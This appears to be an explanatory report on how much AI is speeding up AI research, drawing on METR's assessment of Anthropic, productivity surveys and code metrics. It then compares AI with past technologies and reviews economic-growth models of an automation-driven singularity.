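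Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. Without them, it is unclear what it means for progress to be twice as fast. If ECI points above 150 were easier to gain than those below, steady improvement would look like acceleration. A scale can still be useful for a particular purpose. For a feedback loop, that purpose is predicting how much more research an AI laboratory gets done with a better model, which requires separate evidence.

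### Trials and surveys of AI's effect on work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from open-source projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested older tools on software the programmers already knew in detail, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The gap between belief and measurement remains relevant because most later figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

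METR (2026) reported that newer models appeared to speed programmers up in a follow-up study, but this time METR had trouble finding a fair sample. Some programmers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they wanted to use it for. The missing people and tasks were probably those that AI helped most. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, and programmers withheld every task that it sped up, the trial would find no effect.

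Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. According to a post by the LessWrong user wunan, heavy users at Anthropic once estimated that AI multiplied their output by a median of two and a mean of more than three. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of the company's research staff was about fourfold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, averaged about twelvefold. These polls asked different people different questions. Still, if people always exaggerate by a similar factor, the rise between polls reflects a real gain even though every estimate is too high.

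In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that such a survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people answer this kind of question inaccurately. Anthropic also thinks the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

### Company figures on automated research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since longer code is not necessarily more useful.

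A comment on an estimate by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa gives one way to interpret the eightfold rise. If programming used to take half of an engineer's time, and each unit of code still requires the same amount of other work, then making programming instant would only double the engineer's output, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now do much less of the other work per line, or that much of the extra code is for things they would not have thought worth the effort before. Anthropic gives examples of both, including more than 800 fixes to one type of error that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years.

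Its other results are about research itself:

- **Speeding up a fixed program.** Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
- **Running a whole project.** AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.
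- **Choosing the next step.** In 129 research sessions that had gone off course, another copy of Claude judged whether a model's suggestion was better than what the person had done. The share of wins rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

The last result comes closest to testing judgement, but Anthropic picked moments when the person had made a poor choice, so the model's wins do not show that it chooses better than researchers in general. The rise over time is more informative, provided that the AI judge is not biased towards newer versions of itself.

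OpenAI has published less detail relevant to the pace of research. It reported that the share of research computation used for AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. This measures how much the company uses AI, which could grow much faster than the results. Faisal writes that OpenAI's own data, like METR's tests, show that AI is weak at work that requires judgement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

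Polls and code counts cover parts of the research process, but METR tried to measure the result for a whole company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

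Brinsa reports that most of the team concluded that the performance of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks was probably improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the slope of AECI scores before and after October 2025 and repeated the comparison in several ways.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
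|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval allows only for error in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across test questions, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection applies here because the assumption determines how large each step on the scale is.

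METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic's models also improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. The later, unreleased models continued along the steeper line, which made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

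METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

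Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic withheld.

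An earlier episode suggests why outside access matters. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, and that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

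### How much AI must have helped

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have raised researchers' output by much more than a factor of two, because capability depends on both algorithms and training computation. If each used to supply half of the growth in capability and computation kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for that growth to double. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

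Better algorithms require computation for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the necessary gain at very roughly tenfold. The Slack polls gave a similar figure, twelvefold, but the agreement is weak support for either number because both are rough and the polls asked people only about their own work.

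Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reasoning leaves out a likely response. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has good reason to buy more computers to test them. The training computation that METR ruled out as a cause is a different input from the computation used for research. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to:

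(labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 5.3 times as much labour if labour alone increased, but only 2.5 times as much if research computation also rose 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that when computation rises too, AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, instead of 80%.

The extra computer purchases behind past progress can reasonably be credited to AI, since they were arguably worthwhile only because AI produced more ideas. But a loop that has to run on fixed hardware cannot gain from such purchases, even when the company's researchers speed up.

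### Why a doubled pace does not show self-sustaining acceleration

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress even if it is far too weak to sustain itself. With a reproduction number of 0.5, in Burtsev's terms, each improvement leads to half as much further improvement, so the feedback doubles the effect of people's work but does not keep accelerating progress. A loop with a reproduction number above 1 would also reach a doubled pace before going higher, so one measurement is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

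Cotra makes a good argument that AI's contribution must keep growing even to hold progress at twice its old pace. In the standard model, if research effort had to triple each year to maintain the old pace, it would have to grow ninefold a year to maintain twice that pace, because ideas would become harder to find twice as fast. If the company's other inputs still tripled each year, the multiple by which AI raises their output would have to triple too. A multiple of ten today would have to be about 30 next year. If the pace stayed doubled for several years, that would therefore be strong evidence that AI's help was growing, though only by enough to keep the pace from falling.

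The next change in pace would be the most useful further evidence, though it will take time to appear. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, six months will bring as much progress as a year did at the old rate. If it climbs evenly from two to three times the old rate over a year, the first six months will bring 1.125 years' worth. The difference is about six weeks of progress at the old rate, much less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. After a full year, the difference will be six months of progress at the old rate, which a good index might detect.

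If Anthropic published how fast its research computing power, staff and use of AI had grown, outsiders could estimate how much of any acceleration in its progress would remain if its hardware stayed fixed. A company could also test this directly by giving some teams a fixed amount of computing power for several months while their AI models improved.

The gain per ECI point needs a better measurement than polls, since the loop sustains itself only if that gain exceeds very roughly 15%. Companies could randomly assign research projects to successive models and compare how much each team achieves. Staff may object less to working with last month's model than to working with none, which would reduce the selection problem METR encountered. The trials would have to last long enough to include choosing a direction and abandoning bad ideas, the parts of research where models still do worst and faster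 programming helps least.

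## Historical analogies and how long inventions take to change society

AI could improve very quickly inside the companies that build it while most workplaces change little. To estimate how long its wider effects will take, forecasters often compare it with an earlier invention. Steam engines took about 80 years to have a large effect on British productivity, and electricity took about 40 years in the United States, but the internet reached half of American adults within a decade of the web's release. These comparisons lead to very different forecasts, so it matters why the delays differed.

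### Steam power and the arithmetic of small shares

A technology can grow exponentially for decades with almost no effect on the economy if it starts small. Economists estimate the effect by growth accounting, in which they multiply the growth of the technology's equipment by its share of national income, then add the savings from making the equipment better.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much the growing use of steam engines added to productivity growth in Britain. From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and steam engines accounted for 0.4% of national income. The extra engines added 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.02 percentage points, to yearly productivity growth. From 1870 to 1910, steam power per worker grew at the same rate, but steam engines' share of national income was 2.2%, so the extra engines added about 0.09 points.

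Total steam power rose from 5,000 horsepower in 1760 to 9.7 million in 1907, growing about 5% a year on average. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water power until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Early steam power was also expensive. In a Manchester textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. High-pressure engines burned much less coal, but they became economical for textile mills only after engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. Until then, many mill owners had good reason to keep their water wheels.

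The table shows Crafts's estimates for steam, including railways, next to figures for American computers and communications equipment that he took from the economists Oliner and Sichel.

| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
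| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam therefore contributed most in the third quarter of the 19th century, well after the period people usually call the Industrial Revolution.

### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, with 82 customers. Practical electric motors existed by the 1890s, but according to the software company Cutover, electricity still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899. Its share reached about half by 1920 and more than three-quarters by the end of the 1920s.

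The economic historian Paul David made electricity's delayed effect on productivity famous. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), he compared it with the disappointing early effect of computers. He argued that only a new kind of factory could get the full benefit of electricity.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners put machines where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, and had to keep the shafts turning even if only a few machines were in use. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved little.

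The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work was done, build on a single floor, and use the space under the roof for cranes and better lighting. A breakdown no longer stopped a whole row of machines. But these changes required new buildings, and an owner whose steam-powered factory still ran well had little reason to abandon it. Managers also had to learn to organise the new factories and train people to work in them.

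Productivity in American manufacturing barely rose in the 1910s, then grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s. David attributed roughly half of this acceleration to the spread of electric motors. The 40-year delay need not apply to other inventions. In an earlier version of the paper, David stressed that such transitions depend on particular circumstances and earlier choices, which in this case included the factories already built around steam.

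### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. At the time he was largely right. American productivity outside farming grew by about 1.4% a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.5% in the early 1990s and 2.4% from 1996 to 2001. In Crafts's table, the contribution of computers and communications to this growth rose by 0.92 percentage points between the last two periods, slightly more than the total increase in the growth rate. Productivity growth slowed again in the mid-2000s.

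In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) found that computers had contributed more to growth each year before 1990 than steam ever did. He thought the real puzzle was therefore why people had expected more, sooner. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which nobody did for steam engines. This adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the contribution of computers, but they still rank ahead of steam without it.

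A more serious limitation of growth accounting is that it does not credit a new machine with the productivity a firm gains by reorganising its work around that machine. The method therefore leaves out much of what David considered most important about electricity. Some critics also argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common, and David later answered them with further evidence for the comparison.

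### How long countries take to adopt technologies

Steam, electricity and computers are only three cases. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. *How do new technologies diffuse* extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones. It found an average delay of 41 years and again found that the delay had shortened. Part of the shortening could come from the choice of data, since researchers cannot yet observe a 45-year delay for a technology invented in 1990.

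These figures measure when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

The shape of the growth curve also depends on whether researchers measure a technology's arrival or its use. The number of households with electricity levels off once every household has a connection, but the amount each one uses can keep growing as it buys more appliances. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that technologies do not spread along an S-curve when measured by how intensively people use them.

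### How far AI has spread

AI spread far faster than the historical average for new inventions. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market models went on sale. In a survey conducted between November 2025 and January 2026, 69% of businesses in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported using AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

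*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked nearly 6,000 senior executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%.

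A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under 0.5 percentage points a year. That is more than steam contributed at its peak and less than computers contributed before 1990, so the executives were in effect forecasting that AI would contribute about as much as earlier major technologies. But they were judging the AI of 2025, before the much more capable systems of 2026.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

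In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will change society over decades. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. They do not assume that AI will stop improving.

A new capability must pass through several stages before it affects society. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as coding assistants. Some people then start using the products, and finally organisations, habits and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up the first does not speed up the others by the same amount.

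Adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple methods that are decades old. The software company Epic built a more complex system to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which came too late to warn the doctor.

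**People and organisations change slowly.** By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The essay uses David's factories as its model for how long the rest of the change could take.

**Many products can improve only through use in the real world.** In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two resulting delays. Developers have to wait for a product to encounter situations where it fails, and customers may not want to be the people it fails on. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of self-driving taxis that crowded into the same car park and kept honking at each other at night, a problem nobody had anticipated.

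In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because these limits lie outside the technology and AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong about AI's effects if recursive self-improvement happens.

### Objections to the argument

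*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the essay it criticizes understates how different AI may be from earlier technologies. Three differences are especially relevant to the speed of change.

The most obvious difference between AI and electricity is that AI spreads over devices people already own. A factory owner had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity, but anyone with a phone can use a new AI model on the day a company releases it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but reply that access is not the same as use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, then took about a year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

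That last example also supports their critics. OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, chose automatically when to use the slower reasoning, and its use rose dramatically. Millions of people changed how they used AI without learning anything new or deciding to change, whereas no electricity company could have rearranged its customers' factories overnight.

AI can also do some of the work of adoption. An electric motor could not design a better factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's old databases and teach employees how to use it. It can also translate very large programs into another programming language, a job so laborious that many organisations keep outdated software instead. These abilities should shorten delays caused by a shortage of technical labour.

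AI will help less with changes that require several parties to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI system could write the replacement software quickly, but governments, airlines and unions would still have to approve it and decide who is responsible if it fails.

The third difference is that an AI company can use a new system before anyone outside has seen it. It does not need to find customers or persuade other firms to reorganise, and its staff understand the product unusually well. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. By November 2026, METR had judged that AI was the main cause of faster progress at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about hospitals and government offices, but we can infer little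 from their account about how fast capability can grow inside an AI company.

Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's slow effect on jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their reply that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Their argument about risk rests instead on whether defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do.

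### What happened to software in 2026

Software is a good test of these arguments because programmers adopt new tools quickly and seldom need a regulator's permission. If AI's effects shrink before they reach customers even in software, they will probably shrink more in other industries.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI with similar ones who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, the changes a programmer saves, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

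Developers' gains from AI were much smaller closer to the finished product. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. LeadDev, an industry publication, reports a 741% rise in lines of code but only a 20% rise in releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain the pattern by human bottlenecks, such as reviewing and testing code, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that coding and the remaining human work each account for half of the effort behind a release. The standard formula is then:

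Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Y is the number of releases, X is the amount of coding and H is the amount of other human work, all set to 1 at the start. The exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of 0.25. If H stays the same, releases rise by 24% when coding rises by 180%, and even unlimited coding would raise them by only 26%. But if coding no longer took any human time and programmers spent all the time saved on the other work, H would double and releases would rise by about 150%.

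Most of the potential gain in this example therefore comes from reorganising the work, as it did in the factories David studied. But a software team can reassign its programmers within weeks, much faster than a factory owner could put up the new building that reorganising required.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) describes a company that told its 802 developers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review) rose from 21 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Output also slightly more than doubled among the 246 people who were active in both periods, so the company had not simply replaced slow developers with fast ones.

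Between July 2025 and April 2026, one company's monthly spending on an AI coding tool rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on the tool for each pull request, although $856 is still far less than a programmer's monthly pay.

A pull request is also an intermediate step, so this result does not conflict with the small rise in releases on GitHub. Neither study measured how much users benefited. App-store figures exclude programs that people write for themselves or their employers, where easier coding may have its largest effect.

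### A test for historical analogies

A historical analogy is a reasonable guide to timing if the old and new technologies have their effect through the same mechanism, are limited by the same step, and require the same kind of user to change. The table applies this test to the three most common comparisons.

| Earlier case | Mechanism | Limiting step | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | Flexible power let owners rearrange production | Replacing old factories | Factory owners, managers and workers |
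| Industrial Revolution | Machines and coal replaced muscle and water power | Making machines good and cheap enough | Mill owners first, then most of the workforce |
| Internet | Cheap communication became more useful as more people joined | Connecting homes and offices | Individuals first, then firms |

The adoption of electricity is a good analogy for the adoption of AI at a large insurer or hospital, where AI has to fit into procedures designed without it. In both cases, an established organisation has to reorganise around the new technology, and this is the slow step, although procedures may be quicker to replace than factory buildings. Unlike electricity, AI can also help plan the reorganisation. The analogy fails for an AI company, which uses its own AI and may be limited mainly by the computers available for experiments.

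The Industrial Revolution partly resembles AI, since machines took over work that people had done. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) adds that steam, like AI, could be useful in many industries, unlike a better bread oven. But steam was limited by the cost of a horsepower, which took about 50 years to halve, whereas the cost of computing has often halved within two or three. We can therefore learn little about AI from steam's 80-year delay. The Industrial Revolution also included many changes besides steam, which added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in the early 19th century.

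The internet is the closest match for how individuals get access to AI. Its spread was limited mainly by the need to get people connected, which is largely no longer an obstacle because most people are already online. The analogy is weaker for how adoption spreads, because a chatbot is useful to its first user, unlike email, which is useful only if other people have it. Using the internet also rarely required a firm to let a machine make decisions for which the firm was legally responsible.

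The choice among these analogies can change a forecast by decades. The next table uses the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the starting point for AI.

| Earlier technology | Start and effect | Delay | Same delay from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent in 1769 to a large effect on productivity | 80 years | 2102 |
| Electricity | First central station in 1882 to a large effect on productivity | 40 years | 2062 |
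| Computers | First microprocessor in 1971 to faster productivity growth in 1996 | 25 years | 2047 |
| Internet | Release of the web in 1991 to half of American adults online in 2000 | 9 years | 2031 |

Part of this spread comes from measuring different things. The internet date is based on how many people use the technology, and the others are based on productivity. The starting points are also debatable. Counting from the first electronic computers of the 1940s doubles the delay for computers to about 50 years, and counting AI from the neural network breakthrough of 2012 makes every date ten years earlier.

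The Industrial Revolution can support opposite forecasts. Someone who compares AI with the steam engine might expect decades of small effects. But Hanson, who treated industry as a jump to a new mode of growth, calculated that another such jump would make the economy double within weeks.

Using different historical comparisons for different users of AI is more accurate than choosing one for AI as a whole. A hospital that needs approval for a diagnostic system may take as long to change as factories did. A software company can reorganise in months, and a criminal can use AI to write fraudulent emails without reorganising anything.

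## Whether AI could speed up growth of the whole economy

The economist Charles Jones (2026) notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, while steam, electricity and computers each took over work that people had done. Some economists expect AI to leave growth close to that rate for decades, and others think it could raise growth tenfold. They use much the same equations but disagree about how quickly machines could take over the remaining work.

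### From automated tasks to growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation. They begin with a model by Joseph Zeira, in which each task needs labour until someone automates it, and capital (machines, buildings and software) after that. Output is:

Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

If machines do a share α of all tasks and technology improves by g a year, output per person grows by g/(1−α) a year in the long run. This is faster than g because people invest part of the extra output in more machines. If g is 1%, output per person grows by 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the tasks, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine-tenths.

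Under this model, automation should have raised both growth and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, but neither rose much for most of the 20th century. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that people may have invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones. Aghion and colleagues develop a different explanation, based on Baumol's cost disease. When automation makes a product much cheaper, people buy more of it but often spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, became far more productive, and its share of the economy shrank towards zero. Spending shifts to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce, so overall growth comes to depend on those things.

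The effect is strongest when tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and people still do a share h of all tasks. Output then cannot exceed a limit proportional to 1/h², however many machines there are. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, this limit rises by 2% a year. The economy can therefore grow steadily while approaching full automation. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when almost all tasks are automated, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

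Under the same formula, output would grow by 20% a year only if machines took over almost 9% of the remaining tasks every year and the stock of machines grew as fast as output.

If machines did every task, output would simply be AK, and its growth rate would be:

sA − δ

Here s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s is 25%, δ is 5% and each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 3.3% a year. Doubling A, the output per dollar of capital, raises growth to 11.7%, and doubling it again raises growth to 28%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also concludes that fully automated production would greatly increase growth, even without automated research.

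Growth in this case keeps rising as technology improves, but a finite-time singularity requires another loop, in which machines also do the research. Suppose machines do all the research, and inputs nobody can multiply, such as land and human labour, earn a share f of income. Each doubling of technology then eventually produces 1/f doublings of output, and the extra output funds more research. The loop leads to a singularity if r, the returns to research effort, is larger than f. With r at 0.3, about the value for crop research, there would be no singularity if f were two-thirds, but there would be if f fell to a fifth. Hard-to-find ideas are therefore less of an obstacle when the whole economy can fund more researchers.

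### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on the cost of computing, asked what signs should appear in national statistics if such an acceleration were near. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021) set the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's model, the outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, they make up a growing share of production. Since they also help to produce more capital, growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, even huge improvements in computing eventually stop speeding up growth. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a fixed workforce and capital that became 10% more productive each year. Growth exploded after about 70 years, and so did wages, although workers' share of income shrank towards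 zero.

Nordhaus first examined American spending on 89 categories of consumer goods and services since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol's theory predicts, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then applied six tests to production. The table compares his results with those in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which repeats three of the tests with data up to July 2026.

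| Sign of a coming acceleration | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear: elasticity close to 1 | Not tracked: hard to estimate |
| Productivity growth is rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes: by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No: the ratio fell slowly | Not tracked: could point either way |
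| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official statistics miss large productivity gains | No sign of this outside information technology | Not tracked: no regular data |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income passed 80%. He extended the actual trend in capital's share and found that it would reach that level in about 2100. The trend in information capital implied an even later date. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near and was probably at least a century away.

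The newest figures barely change Nordhaus's date. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers outside farming received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The other 47.3% went to capital, as Nordhaus broadly defines it. If capital's share kept rising by 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 2096. But a constant yearly increase is a doubtful basis for forecasting an acceleration, and growth in Nordhaus's own simulation looked ordinary for decades before it exploded.

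The Stanford Digital Economy Lab labels evidence "strong" when an indicator is higher than in 95% of simulations that start from its 2010 level and assume no further trend, so a share that simply continued its earlier rise could qualify. Of the lab's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence, four give mild evidence, and six, including growth in output and productivity, are neutral. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation.

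One of the neutral indicators is especially relevant to a feedback loop. It measures the share of spending on electronics that ultimately goes to capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human work. The share has been flat or slightly falling.

### The loop from output back to AI

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research helps others, as when better software speeds up chip design. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

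Cunningham and colleagues apply this theory to AI and express the condition as a sum of three loops:

S + T + E > 1

S is the software loop, in which better algorithms produce AI that finds even better algorithms. In T, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for data and for computers to train the next models. In E, the extra output pays for computers that researchers use to find better algorithms. The strength of each loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. But the strengths of the three loops add together, so AI progress could accelerate even if S were too weak to cause this alone.

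As a rough calculation, the estimate that each ECI point makes research about 9% more productive implies that S is about 0.6, which leaves T and E to supply the other 0.4. If computers account for two-thirds of research effort, this would require each ECI point to raise the economic output that pays for computers by about 4%.

To meet this condition for the whole economy, AI would have had to raise national output by more than 80% over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, far more than it has. An AI company can meet the condition much more easily. Cunningham and colleagues report that such companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and a tripling over 16 points is about 7% per point.

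However, revenue also grows because more people start using AI, and the companies have funded most of their spending with investors' money. Revenue cannot keep tripling once AI companies account for a large part of the economy. After that, the loop depends on how much AI raises everyone else's output.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The six years start when software research no longer needs people, not today. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but other economists dispute whether it will.

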